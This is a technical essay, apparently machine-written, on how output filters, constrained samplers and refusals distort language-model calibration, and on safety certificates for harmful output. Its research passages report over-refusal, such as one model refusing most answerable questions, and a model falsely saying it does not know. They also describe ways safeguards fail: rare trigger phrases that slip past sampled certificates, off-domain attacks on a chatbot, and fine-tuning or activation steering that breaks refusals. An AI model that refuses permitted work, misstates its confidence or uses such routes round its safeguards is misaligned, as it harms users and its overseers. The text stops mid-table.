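Suppose someone asks a model whether a burglar could pick a certain lock in under a minute. The model has a 0.8 probability of beginning its reply with "likely" and a 0.2 probability of beginning it with "unlikely". It is calibrated, so a burglar could pick 80% of the locks for which it gives these probabilities in under a minute. The filter blocks instructions for picking locks. Such instructions follow in 90% of the replies that begin with "likely" and in none that begin with "unlikely".

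Exact conditioning keeps a tenth of the "likely" replies and all of the "unlikely" ones. This leaves total probabilities of 0.08 and 0.20, so the probability of "likely" falls from 0.8 to 0.08/0.28 = 0.286. Masking leaves it at 0.8 because the filter allows the word "likely" and acts only on what comes after it.

A user who asked ten times would see "likely" about three times with the exact sampler and eight times with masking. If we treat these shares as the model's confidence, the exact sampler raises the average Brier score from 0.16 to 0.42. It still does better on fidelity to the truncated distribution, with a KL divergence of zero, compared with at least 0.57 for the masked replies.

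The exact sampler makes the mistake described in the previous section by treating a rule about what the model may say as evidence about the world. It makes "likely" rarer because the filter forbids most of the explanations for it, even though that restriction has nothing to do with the lock. Masking avoids this only because the verdict comes before the explanation. It can still make the explanation worse, since the model must follow "likely" with one of the few explanations the filter allows.

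### When the reasoning comes first

Masking loses this advantage if the model reasons before it gives a verdict, as many current models do. If the same explanations came before the verdict, and the filter could recognise the forbidden ones from their first token, masking would remove them and the probability of "likely" would fall to 0.286, as in the truncated distribution.

It can do worse if the filter recognises forbidden text only later. Suppose the model begins its reasoning with "The pins" or "Reviewers", each with a probability of 0.5:

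- After "The pins", it explains how to pick the lock and concludes "likely" 98% of the time. The other 2% of the time, it says the pins are well protected and concludes "unlikely".
- After "Reviewers", it writes nothing forbidden and concludes "likely" 62% of the time.

Without a filter, the probability of "likely" is again 0.49 + 0.31 = 0.80. With masking, half of the replies still begin with "The pins", but the filter then blocks the instructions, so these replies all continue with the claim that the pins are well protected. The probability of "likely" falls to 0.31. The exact sampler rarely produces that improbable argument, and the probability of "likely" is 0.31/0.51 = 0.61.

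| Order of the reply | No filter (calibrated) | Masking | Exact conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict first | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Reasoning first | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.61 |

The exact sampler is now closer to the calibrated value but still well below it. The masked replies are more misleading than a wrong verdict alone, because each includes a coherent argument that the model almost never makes without the filter.

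One way to protect the model's verdict from distortion is to let the model reason freely and filter only the reply the user sees. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) proposes this for outputs that must follow a fixed format. The model first writes an unconstrained draft, then generates the final output with the draft in view. This tends to make the allowed tokens more probable, so masking changes the distribution less at each step.

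In the lock example, the verdict would be "likely" in 80% of the drafts, and the final replies could repeat it without the instructions. If a reply fails the filter, the system has to keep the draft and redraw only the reply. If it discards both, it is conditioning on the filter again, and the share of "likely" falls back to 28.6%. The operator also has to keep the draft hidden, since it may contain the instructions the filter is meant to block.

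### Why exact sampling is expensive

Correcting the bias requires computing s(a), the chance of finishing with an allowed reply, for every possible next token a. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that these probabilities are #P-hard to compute in general. This is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logical formula, which nobody knows how to do efficiently.

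The proof uses a model that writes a random true or false value for each of a formula's m variables. If the values satisfy the formula, the model stops. Otherwise, it writes one more token before stopping. The probability that the output has the shorter length is the number of solutions divided by 2ᵐ. With three variables and five solutions, for example, it is 5/8. Anyone who could compute this probability could therefore count the solutions.

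This is a worst case, and some rules are easy to apply. Pachet and Roy note that a rule about only the opening of a reply can be applied without knowing what comes later. In general, a rule against dangerous instructions anywhere in the reply does depend on what comes later, so a corrected sampler has to use more computation or approximate.

### Redrawing and reweighting

Rejection sampling, the exact method of redrawing whole replies until one passes, also underlies some safety certificates. It can need a very large number of draws. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked a model for database test files in a strict format, and only 2 of 500 passed. Longer replies need more draws. Melcer and colleagues point out that if each token has a chance p of breaking the rule, a reply of d tokens needs 1/(1 − p)ᵈ draws on average.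 At p = 1%, that is about 7 draws for 200 tokens but 23,000 for 1,000 tokens.

Some samplers use earlier failures to adjust later sampling. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) describes an exact method that rules out beginnings that led to invalid outputs. In some tests, its rejection rate fell to between 70% and 95% after 100 samples, while a simpler method that only avoided repeating failed outputs still rejected over 99% after 1,000. An earlier method, ASAp, also records dead ends and lowers the probability of the tokens that led to them. It approaches the truncated distribution over many samples, but *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it needed about 84 minutes to produce one sample with a full database grammar.

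Adaptive weighted rejection sampling, from Lipkin and colleagues, works on single tokens. It draws a token, checks it, and if the token is forbidden, removes it and draws again. This gives the same next-token distribution as masking but typically needs only two or three checks, while masking checks all 100,000 or more tokens. On a pattern-matching task, it took 0.13 seconds per example, compared with 6.91 seconds for full masking.

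To correct the bias, the software keeps drawing until a second token passes and estimates the step's Z as

(1 − ψ) / (n + 1)

where ψ is the total probability of the tokens it rejected before the first success and n is the number of rejections in both rounds. If the only forbidden token has a probability of 0.6, the estimate is 1, 0.5 or 0.2 on any one run, but it averages the correct 0.4.

Sequential Monte Carlo then uses these estimates as weights. It generates several replies in parallel, multiplies each reply's weight by its estimated Z at every step, and occasionally drops replies with low weights and copies those with high ones. The results approach the truncated distribution as the number of replies grows.

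In the lock example with the verdict first, 80 of 100 replies would begin with "likely", and each of their weights would fall to about 0.1 when the filter blocked the instructions. The other 20 would each keep a weight of 1. The weighted share of "likely" would then be about 8/28 = 0.286, so the correction, working as designed, would move the verdict away from the calibrated 0.8.

Lipkin and colleagues tested the method with five replies at a time. The first column of results is for the same token sampler without weights, which has the same bias as masking.

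| Task | Uncorrected | Corrected | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 56.9% | 60.8% | 1.07 → 5.33 |
| Structured documents (JSON) | 78.1% | 90.3% | 3.78 → 10.51 |
| Describing a goal in a planning language | 18.0% | 52.8% | 0.77 → 2.62 |
| Drug-like molecules (quality score) | 0.568 | 0.568 | 0.58 → 1.52 |
| Matching text patterns | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.13 → 0.36 |

The two tasks without gains have checkers that allow a partial output only if some valid ending exists, which makes dead ends less of a problem. A guard model that checks a partial reply can't guarantee that a valid ending exists.

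### Predicting what the filter will block

Another approach is to estimate s(a) in advance. Dang and colleagues train a hidden Markov model to imitate the language model. This statistical model is simple enough for software to compute exactly how often it would satisfy the rule after each possible next token. They combine its predictions with the language model's own probabilities to propose tokens, and use sequential Monte Carlo to correct the remaining error.

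This method, called a tractable proposal, guarantees that every output satisfies the rule within its length limit. Masking doesn't guarantee this, because a model can run out of tokens before it closes its brackets. With four outputs generated in parallel, 95.3% of JSON function calls generated with masking were valid, compared with 100% for the tractable proposal. As with Lipkin and colleagues' method, the output distribution converges to the truncated distribution only as the number of parallel outputs grows.

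On database queries, the tractable proposal was slightly more accurate than masking when both used eight parallel outputs and the same correction (69.1% against 67.2%). With a single output, which gets no correction, it was less accurate (56.2% against 59.8%). Generation took 3 to 10 times as long as with no constraint, depending on the size of the simpler model, and preparing that model took roughly two to five hours on a graphics processor.

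Özgü and colleagues use a predictor called SHIM, which needs less compute. They generate 1,000 unfiltered outputs, label each as valid or invalid, and train a small model to predict validity from the next token and the current position in the grammar. Training takes at most five minutes. Across 14 grammars, SHIM's KL divergence from the truncated distribution was on average four to five times lower than masking's. One version was slightly faster than masking, at 2.52 seconds per output against 2.97, probably because it avoided needlessly long outputs.

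SHIM guarantees valid outputs but not convergence to the truncated distribution, because its correction depends on the accuracy of its predictions. For one of the four database queries tested, plain masking came closer to that distribution than SHIM did. A safety version would also need a substitute for the position in the grammar, since no grammar defines harmful text.

### Revising and backtracking

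The remaining methods let masking make a mistake and then repair it. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which revises a finished output again and again. The software starts with a masked output w, cuts it at a random point and regenerates the rest with masking to get a new output w′. It accepts the new output with probability

min(1, p(w′) × q(w | w′) / (p(w) × q(w′ | w)))

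where p is the model's original probability and q(w′ | w) is the chance of proposing w′ when the current output is w.

In the three-digit example, suppose the software always regenerates the whole sequence. Masking proposes 100 twice as often as 001, so the software always accepts a move from 100 to 001 but accepts the reverse move only half the time. Over many steps, each allowed sequence comes up a third of the time.

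Every output satisfies the rule, and the distribution gets steadily closer to the truncated one. After ten steps, the KL divergence was 2.1 to 5.1 times lower than masking's, depending on how the software chose the cutting point. But each step generates another full or partial output, and Özgü and colleagues found the method 2.4 to 20 times slower than SHIM.

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues also used the outputs to test database software. The best variant's outputs exercised 33.7% of the program's branches, compared with 28.3% for masking. But among the three variants, those closer to the truncated distribution exercised slightly fewer branches. The researchers tested only one language model.

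Backtracking corrects the text during generation. In the matrix example, once AdapTrack detects that "rank" is forbidden, it recalculates the probability of the earlier token "matrix", which falls from 60.46% to 0.55%. It then keeps "matrix" with a probability of 0.55/60.46, or about 0.9%, and otherwise goes back and picks a different token. Li and colleagues prove that the sequences explored so far keep their relative probabilities from the original model.

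On 419 functions whose names had changed between versions of a library, AdapTrack raised one model's share of correct first attempts from 11.0% with masking to 50.6%. On real code from GitHub, the largest relative gain was from 29.8% to 41.4%. AdapTrack called the language model 20% to 60% more often than masking.

Approximately aligned decoding (Melcer et al.) gives up the exact guarantee to save time. After an error, it usually backtracks only to a recent token the model was uncertain about. In a simulation with three-letter strings and one of the harder rules, its KL divergence from the truncated distribution was 0.15, compared with 0.38 for masking and 0.001 for ASAp.

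In the banned-vowel test, four AI researchers rated the quality of the method's text 4.52 out of 5, close to the 4.68 for unfiltered text and well above the 3.56 for masking. The method needed 4.2 model calls per output token, compared with 321 for ASAp, which often used up its allowance of model calls after a few words.

All of these methods assume the model writes from left to right. Diffusion language models instead fill in many positions at once over several rounds. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) describes a method that samples exactly from the allowed combinations in each round, but this doesn't make the final text follow the truncated distribution. On one set of function calls, accuracy rose from 63.9% to 71.5%, and the method took less than 5% more time.

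Their method also uses each token's probability after filtering as a confidence score to choose which tokens to commit to first. This works well for a formatting rule, because a token that fits the rule is more likely to be right. With a safety rule, the score would rise whenever the filter removed alternatives, whether or not the remaining token was true.

### From grammar rules to safety rules

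Researchers have tested most of these samplers on grammars and code, and have measured accuracy, quality or closeness to the truncated distribution, not calibration. The experiment in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* comes closest to testing a safety rule because it uses a list of bad words, but it limited outputs to 20 new tokens. Melcer and colleagues say their method could prevent profanity and invented personal data, but they tested it on banned vowels and on code that calls nonexistent functions.

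The gains in accuracy may not extend to safety filtering, because a safety filter, unlike a grammar, may block the right answer. When the filter does this, a better sampler reproduces the distortion more accurately, as in the lock example.

Checking text for harm as it is generated is also harder than checking it for grammar. Melcer and colleagues assume that once a text contains an error, nothing added later can remove it. That is true of a banned word but not always of harmful content, since a reply might quote a dangerous medical myth to refute it. A filter that blocks the myth at its first words also blocks the refutation.

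Filters also make mistakes, such as blocking a harmless word because it contains a profane one. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) examines a similar fault in a code checker that rejects some valid programs. When a model tried to call a function it had not yet defined, the checker blocked the call and the model had to use an existing function. Such errors pushed the model toward programs it would otherwise almost never write, and fewer of its programs worked. An exact sampler would remove the bias caused by masking but not this fault, because it would condition on the same mistaken rule.

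## Refusals and the calibration of the answers that remain

Refusing avoids the distortion from rescaling, but it can still change the ECE by changing which questions are scored. Suppose a test has 60 easy questions, which a model answers with 0.9 confidence and 90% accuracy, and 40 hard ones, which it answers with 0.7 confidence and 50% accuracy. The model is calibrated on the easy questions and overconfident by 0.2 on the hard ones, so its ECE is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. If a filter refuses 30 of the hard questions, only 10 of the remaining 70 are hard, and the ECE falls to 10/70 × 0.2, or about 0.03. If it refuses 50 of the easy questions instead, 40 of the remaining 50 are hard, and the ECE doubles to 0.16.

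| | Questions answered | Accuracy on those | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 100 | 74% | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 30 hard questions refused | 70 | 84% | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 50 easy questions refused | 50 | 58% | 0.16 | 0.25 |

A real filter may remove mostly hard questions, for example by blocking those about drug doses. It could also remove easy ones, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a frozen process, because they contain the word "kill".

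Users who see only the 70 answers in the second row get better calibrated answers on average than users who see all 100. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) describes a method that uses this effect on purpose. It learns to refuse where the model's confidence is likely to be wrong, while still answering a minimum share of questions. But neither the fall from 0.08 to 0.03 nor the rise to 0.16 shows that the filter made the model's confidence more or less accurate.

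### When the filter blocks the right answers

In the table, refusals don't depend on whether the model would have been right, so accuracy within each group stays the same. With a safety filter they may, because some answers are dangerous only if they are true. Suppose a model gives 100 answers about hazardous chemicals with 0.8 confidence, and 80 are right. A filter that blocks accurate hazardous information removes 40 of the right answers and none of the wrong ones. Of the 60 that remain, 40 are right, or 67%, so a calibrated model now looks overconfident by 0.13.

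Medical researchers face the same problem when they know the outcomes of only some patients. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) reports simulations with a perfectly calibrated model of patients' risk. The model still looked calibrated when the observed patients were a random sample, or mostly patients whose outcomes were easy to predict. But it seemed to overestimate risk when selection favoured patients without the outcome, and to underestimate it when selection favoured patients with the outcome.

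### Measurements that allow for refusals

The simplest safeguard is to report coverage, the share of all questions that the system answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) pairs coverage with selective risk, the error rate among the answers given. In the example, coverage falls from 100% to 70% or 50%, so readers can see that the ECE figures describe different sets of questions, but not which questions are missing.

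Another approach is to set a maximum error rate and measure how many questions the system can answer without exceeding it. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) does this for seven models, reporting the share of questions each can answer in an African language without exceeding its English error rate.

If we allow a 10% error rate in the example, the unfiltered model can answer only the 60 easy questions. It can still answer 60 after the filter refuses 30 hard questions, but only 10 after the filter refuses 50 easy ones. This count measures how much useful output the filter removed, but not calibration, because it depends only on how the model's confidences rank its answers. Relabelling the 0.7 answers as 0.5 would bring the ECE to zero but leave the count at 60. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* found the same in real models, where recalibration lowered the ECE in African languages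 but did not change the share of questions the models could answer.

A tester can remove the selection effect by comparing the filtered and unfiltered systems on the same questions. On the 70 questions that the filtered system still answers, both have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03.

The tester can also reweight the answers. Counting each of the 10 remaining hard questions four times restores the original mix, and the ECE returns to 0.08. In the clinical simulations, weighting recovered the true calibration curve even when selection depended on the outcome. But weighting can't help if the filter refuses every question of some kind, because there are no answers of that kind to weight.

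The most complete solution is to score the withheld answers. If an output check blocked them, the operator still has them and can mark them privately. If the model itself refused, the tester has to ask again. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, do this in two passes:

1. They let the model answer or refuse each question, and mark the answers.
2. They repeat only the refused questions, with an instruction that the model must answer, and mark those answers too.

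The Refusal Index is the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting it wrong. It is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if refusals are unrelated to errors. One run shows whether the model refused a question but not how likely it was to refuse, so the index is estimated by assuming that the tendencies to refuse and to err follow a joint normal distribution and finding the correlation that best fits the counts of refusals and errors.

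In the example, this gives about 0.54 when the filter refuses 30 hard questions and −0.58 when it refuses 50 easy ones. A negative value would strongly suggest that something other than a lack of knowledge caused the refusals.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether the index stays stable when a model becomes more cautious. They gave five models instructions that made them refuse more or less often. Between the least and most cautious settings, accuracy on attempted questions rose by an average of 0.49 on a normalised scale, while the index rose by only 0.07. The index's average change was small partly because some rises and falls cancelled out. The average size of its changes, regardless of direction, was 0.18, which is still much smaller than the change in accuracy.

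The tests covered factual questions, and the method may work less well for safety refusals. A model trained to refuse a dangerous question may refuse it again in the second pass, and if it does answer under pressure, that answer may differ from the one it withheld.

### Not knowing and not saying

A model may refuse because it lacks a reliable answer (a knowledge-based refusal) or because it should not give one, whether or not it has one (a safety-based refusal). *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao et al., 2025), a survey of research on abstention, lists three grounds for refusing: the question has no clear answer, the model isn't confident enough, or the reply would conflict with human values such as safety or privacy. In the survey's formal model, the system refuses outright if any one of these grounds applies fully, so the refusal alone doesn't reveal which one did.

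A listener can infer less from a refusal when the model words all its refusals the same way. Suppose a model refuses 40 questions, 20 because it lacks the knowledge to answer and 20 for safety. If forced to answer, it would be right on 20% of the first group and 90% of the second. A listener who could tell the groups apart would have a good estimate of the model's accuracy on each. If every refusal reads "I can't help with that", the listener's best estimate is 55% for every question, which is calibrated on average but off by 35 percentage points for each group.

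Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together and gets a refusal can't tell whether the model has no information or has a confident answer that it isn't allowed to give. They also can't tell whether the refusal is a sign that the combination is dangerous. If the system says "I don't know" when it has a confident answer, it misstates its internal confidence, which is dishonest as Lin and colleagues define the term.

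However, operators may have a reason to keep refusals alike, whatever the reason for them. If a refusal cites safety, someone looking for a hazardous fact can infer that the model may well have it.

### The two kinds of refusal inside a model

If knowledge refusals and safety refusals share a mechanism, safety training could also change how often a model says it doesn't know. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, looked for such a mechanism using sets of four similarly worded questions on the same topic. In a set about finding someone's phone number, for example, one question could name a fictional person, which calls for a knowledge refusal, and another a real private individual, which calls for a safety refusal. Each had a matching control question that the model could safely answer.

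The researchers used three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, plus a version of each that they had trained further to refuse on both grounds. They kept only the 213 sets for which all six models refused where they should and answered both controls.

At each layer of the model, the researchers subtracted the internal activations for a control question from those for the matching refusal, then averaged the differences over all the sets. This gave one direction for knowledge refusals and another for safety refusals. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, peaked at between 0.70 and 0.79, a quarter to halfway through the layers. The two kinds of refusal therefore share a large early signal.

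A classifier trained to tell safety refusals apart from their controls was also 80% to 86% accurate at telling knowledge refusals apart from theirs. But a classifier trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%.

Signals specific to the reason for refusing became strong only in the final layers. In those layers, the shared direction favoured words such as "sorry" and "regret", while the difference between the two directions separated words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues conclude that the model first determines that it will refuse and later determines the grounds. To test whether the directions cause refusals, they added each one to the activations for harmless questions. This generally increased refusals, by a lot in one of the further-trained models but only a little in another.

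This makes it plausible that stronger safety training would also produce more "I don't know" refusals, including on questions the model could answer. The researchers' training runs hint at this, since models taught safety refusals before knowledge refusals lost general ability and gave fewer correct factual answers, while the reverse order preserved both. But the researchers did not measure calibration. They also kept only questions on which all six models behaved as intended, which excluded the borderline cases where the two kinds of refusal are most likely to interfere with each other.

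### Reducing hallucination without weakening refusals

Conversely, making a model more truthful can make it less safe. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) applied two published methods for reducing hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Both methods raised the model's score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but also made it comply with more harmful requests.

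The researchers then built an adjustable version by identifying a direction in the model's activations that promotes false answers and pushing the model the opposite way. A moderate push raised TruthfulQA accuracy from 14.4% to 15.6% and the success rate of harmful requests from 0.8% to 2.2%. The strongest push raised accuracy to 26.1%, but 74.8% of harmful requests then succeeded.

A push that strong could disrupt many things in a model, so the result alone doesn't prove that truthfulness and refusal are linked. Better evidence comes from the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Many of the heads that contributed most to false answers also contributed most to refusals, and interfering with the heads that did both weakened the refusals.

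The proposed remedy is to protect refusals while the model learns something else:

1. Find the heads involved in both refusals and false answers.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into simpler features, and pick out the features related to refusal but not to false answers.
3. At each step of further training, remove the part of the update that would alter those features.

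The model learns from g − Π(g), where g is the update and Π(g) is the component of g in the space of refusal features.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by training the model on common-sense questions, with and without harmful examples mixed in. The table compares the method with LoRA, a standard way to fine-tune a model with little compute.

| Training | Average accuracy on seven tasks | Harmful requests that succeeded |
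|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 0.8% |
| Harmless data, LoRA | 76.4% | 2.9% |
| Harmless data, refusals protected | 75.1% | 0.6% |
| 10% harmful examples added, LoRA | 75.4% | 55.2% |
| 10% harmful examples added, refusals protected | 73.6% | 4.0% |

Protecting refusals lowered accuracy by less than two points. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the protected model trained on harmless data scored 36.5%, compared with 33.2% for LoRA and 34.8% before training. The trade-off therefore isn't inevitable, at least in small models. However, these tests measured accuracy and compliance, not calibration, and a model can give more true answers while remaining just as overconfident about the false ones.

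Mahmoud and colleagues also suggest that aggressive alignment suppresses factual knowledge. But suppressing refusals does not necessarily make a model more truthful. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) found that a version with refusals suppressed scored 7.1 points lower on TruthfulQA. Truthfulness and refusal can share components, so a crude change to either may harm both.

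### How confident models are when they refuse

A model can also state its confidence in a refusal, and a tester can check that confidence if the test specifies when the model should refuse. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides such a test for models that answer from a supplied document. It starts with 100 questions that all the leading models in the study answered correctly, then uses 176 kinds of edit to introduce flaws such as contradictions, ambiguities and missing facts. The model should still answer if the flaw is minor and refuse if it is serious. These refusals concern unreliable information, not harmful requests.

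In the calibration test, each model had to attach one of five confidence levels to every reply, whether an answer or a refusal. Across models, the expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.226 to 0.519 for refusals and from 0.406 to 0.580 for answers. Claude Sonnet 4, the best calibrated model overall, was right 68.5% of the time when it chose the top level (about 95% confidence). GPT-4.1, the worst calibrated, was right 40.6% of the time at that level.

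Muhamed and colleagues conclude that models are better calibrated on refusals than on answers. But the models chose the top confidence level for 73% to 99% of their replies, so the expected calibration error (ECE) mostly reflects how often they were wrong. If every reply had 95% confidence, the ECE ranges would correspond to an accuracy of 43% to 72% for refusals and 37% to 54% for answers. The models may simply have been right more often when they refused. Each model's answers and refusals also concern different questions, which introduces a selection effect into the comparison.

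The scoring also counted a refusal as correct only if the model named the right type of flaw. GPT-4o answered 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but when it rightly refused, it named the right flaw only 54.1% of the time. Part of the measured overconfidence therefore comes from misidentifying the flaw rather than failing to refuse. GPT-4o also refused 62.8% of the questions it should have answered, so its low rate of missed refusals came largely from refusing so often.

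### Why tests reward guessing

Training models to do well on standard tests encourages them to guess rather than express uncertainty. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability p of being right scores p points on average by answering and zero by abstaining, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right raises its expected score.

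*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an exam in which students lose nothing by bluffing. In the example at the start of this section, a model that answers everything scores 74 points with 26 errors, while one that says "I don't know" to all 40 hard questions scores 54 with 6 errors.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight prominent tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at developers' reports on nine recent models, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For every model, the developers reported results on dozens of capability and safety tests but did not report calibration.

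Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few tests for hallucination won't help much while the main tests still reward guessing. They want the main tests to include an explicit confidence target and penalise errors accordingly. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points, and abstaining scores zero. Answering then raises the expected score only when p, the probability of being correct, is greater than k × (1 − p). A penalty of t/(1 − t) points therefore makes answering worthwhile only when p is greater than t.

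With a target of 60%, for example, a wrong answer loses 1.5 points. The model in the example has 0.7 confidence on the hard questions, so it answers them, with an expected gain of 0.7 − 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.25 points each. But it is right only half the time, so it loses an average of 0.25 points each, or 10 points over the 40 questions. A calibrated model would abstain and lose nothing. The penalty therefore rewards accurate confidence as well as abstention, while partial credit for every "I don't know" would reward only abstention.

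Safety tests create the opposite incentive by rewarding refusals of harmful requests. A developer who trains for high scores on both knowledge and safety tests would get a model that seldom refuses for lack of knowledge and often refuses for safety. Its confident guesses would then come from how developers grade knowledge, so removing its safety filter would not stop them.

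## Safety certificates and the models that estimate harm

Safety certificates put a proven upper bound on how much harmful output still gets past a filter. A refusal shows only that the filter acted. The four schemes below bound different quantities, and three of them also change the answers users see.

| Scheme | What the bound limits | Which prompts it covers | Effect on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
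| Sound probabilistic bounds | Total probability of harmful output | One fixed prompt | None |
| C-SafeGen | Average risk score from a guard model | Prompts like those in the test | Redraws flagged claims |
| Domain certification | Probability of each forbidden output | Any prompt | Redraws rejected answers, then abstains |
| Consensus sampling | Probability of unsafe output, relative to the safest models | Any prompt | Favours answers that several models would give, or abstains |

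### Counting harmful outputs

The simplest way to get a bound is to sample many outputs and count the harmful ones. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 independent outputs and a harm classifier flags none of them. If the true probability of a flagged output were p, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number of clean samples. A limit of one in a billion, which Emde and colleagues want for each forbidden output, would take 3 billion clean samples.

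Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided version of this calculation, the Clopper-Pearson interval. It gives 0.12% for the same data, because it splits the 5% between an upper and a lower limit. Sampling doesn't change the model, so this certificate can't affect its calibration.

The limit applies only to prompts chosen in the same way as those in the test. Nazeri and colleagues fix a single prompt. If the tester instead picks 3,000 prompts at random from a log of user requests, the limit applies to the average rate of harmful output across such requests. Suppose one request in 10,000 contains a phrase that always produces harmful output. The test would miss the phrase 74% of the time and the limit of 0.1% would be valid, but anyone who knew the phrase could get harmful output every time.

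The limit on harmful outputs also depends on what share of them the classifier catches. If it catches 80%, a limit of 0.1% on flagged outputs means a limit of 0.125% on harmful ones. If it catches only 10%, the limit on harmful outputs is 1%.

A sample with no harmful replies also can't show that the model is able to produce one. Nazeri and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply by searching the tree of possible replies, starting with probable branches where the model's internal activations resemble those for harmful replies. They add up the probabilities of the harmful replies they find. The sum can't exceed the true probability, because it leaves out any harmful replies the search missed.

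In one experiment, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, how to make an explosive, and counted any reply that named one of three chemicals as harmful. At one setting, sampling found no harmful replies and gave an upper limit of 4.9% on the probability of one. The search used the same amount of computation and proved a lower bound of 0.00006%. The true probability could be anywhere between these two figures, which differ by a factor of about 80,000, so neither is much use as a forecast.

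### Bounding a guard model's scores

C-SafeGen, from Kang and colleagues, applies similar statistics to a system that also filters its output. The guard model gives each reply a risk score, its estimate of the probability that the reply is unsafe. The researchers run the system on a set of test prompts and average the scores. They then use two standard inequalities to calculate upper limits on the average score over all prompts of that kind, and keep the smaller one. With 3,000 test prompts and a score of zero for every reply, the limit at 95% confidence is again 0.1%.

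An operator can also choose a maximum risk and then find the filter settings that satisfy it. Kang and colleagues set the maximum at 10% and tested the system on two sets of harmful requests. The measured risk stayed below 10% at every certified setting.

During generation, the software deletes and redraws any claim the guard model flags. Kang and colleagues state a theorem that the resulting replies follow the truncated distribution, provided that every reply with an unsafe beginning counts as unsafe.

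The theorem can't be true in general for C-SafeGen's procedure, because the procedure goes back only to the start of the flagged claim. Token masking has the same bias on a smaller scale. In the earlier example of the burglar and the lock, the filter blocks most of the explanations that follow the verdict "likely". C-SafeGen would keep the verdict and redraw only the explanation, so "likely" would stay at 80%, whereas the truncated distribution gives it 28.6%. The procedure matches the truncated distribution only if the chance of passing the later checks is the same after every allowed claim. In this example the theorem's failure helps calibration, since 80% was the calibrated value.

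If the software gets stuck on a claim, it perturbs the model's stored internal state, for example by adding random noise, to get more varied text. The theorem excludes this step, but the certificate still covers it because the researchers measure the risk of the whole system. However, nobody can derive the noise's effect on the model's confidence from the original probabilities.

### Rejecting answers outside a narrow domain

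An attacker might get a health chatbot built on a general model to give advice on tax fraud. Emde and colleagues limit this with a second model, the guide, trained only on text from the chatbot's intended domain. The guide gives low probability to text on other topics. It never sees the user's prompt, so an attacker can't influence it.

Their algorithm, VALID, works as follows:

1. The general model L draws a reply y, of N tokens, to the prompt x.
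2. The software accepts the reply if L(y|x) ≤ 2ᵏᴺ × G(y), where G(y) is the guide's probability for the reply and k sets how strict the test is.
3. Otherwise it draws again, and it abstains after T failures.

On each draw, an acceptable reply y has a probability of at most 2ᵏᴺ × G(y). The system makes at most T draws, so it gives that reply with a probability of at most T × 2ᵏᴺ × G(y) for any prompt.

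In an example from Emde and colleagues, the general model gives each token of an off-topic reply a probability of 0.1, while the guide gives it 0.01. With k = 2, the general model's probability can be up to four times the guide's per token, but here it is ten times the guide's, so the software rejects the reply. For a ten-token reply and a single draw, the certificate is (4 × 0.01)¹⁰, or about one in 100 trillion. For an on-topic reply, the guide gives each token 0.05, so the ratio is only 2 and the reply passes.

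When the system does answer, its replies follow the truncated distribution. But this rule can reject a reply just because the general model is confident in it. Suppose a health question has a one-word answer, and the guide gives 0.15 to both "yes" and "no". The general model, which takes the question as input, gives 0.8 to "yes" and 0.2 to "no". With k = 2, "yes" fails because 0.8 is more than four times 0.15, while "no" passes. The system can then only answer "no" or abstain, and with up to five draws, it answers "no" 67% of the time.

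This effect is weaker in longer replies. If the reply contains nine more tokens, each with a ratio of 2, the average ratio per token for the "yes" reply is about 2.2, and both answers pass. The danger is greatest for very short answers, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, and many calibration tests use these.

### Requiring several models to agree

Some harms are impossible to detect by inspecting the output, such as a message hidden in an ordinary-looking image. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a defence that uses several models. The operator assumes that some number s of them are safe but doesn't need to know which ones. The method favours outputs that several of the models are likely to produce.

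Suppose three models choose between three answers, and the operator assumes that two of the models are safe.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of all three | Average of the two lowest | Consensus |
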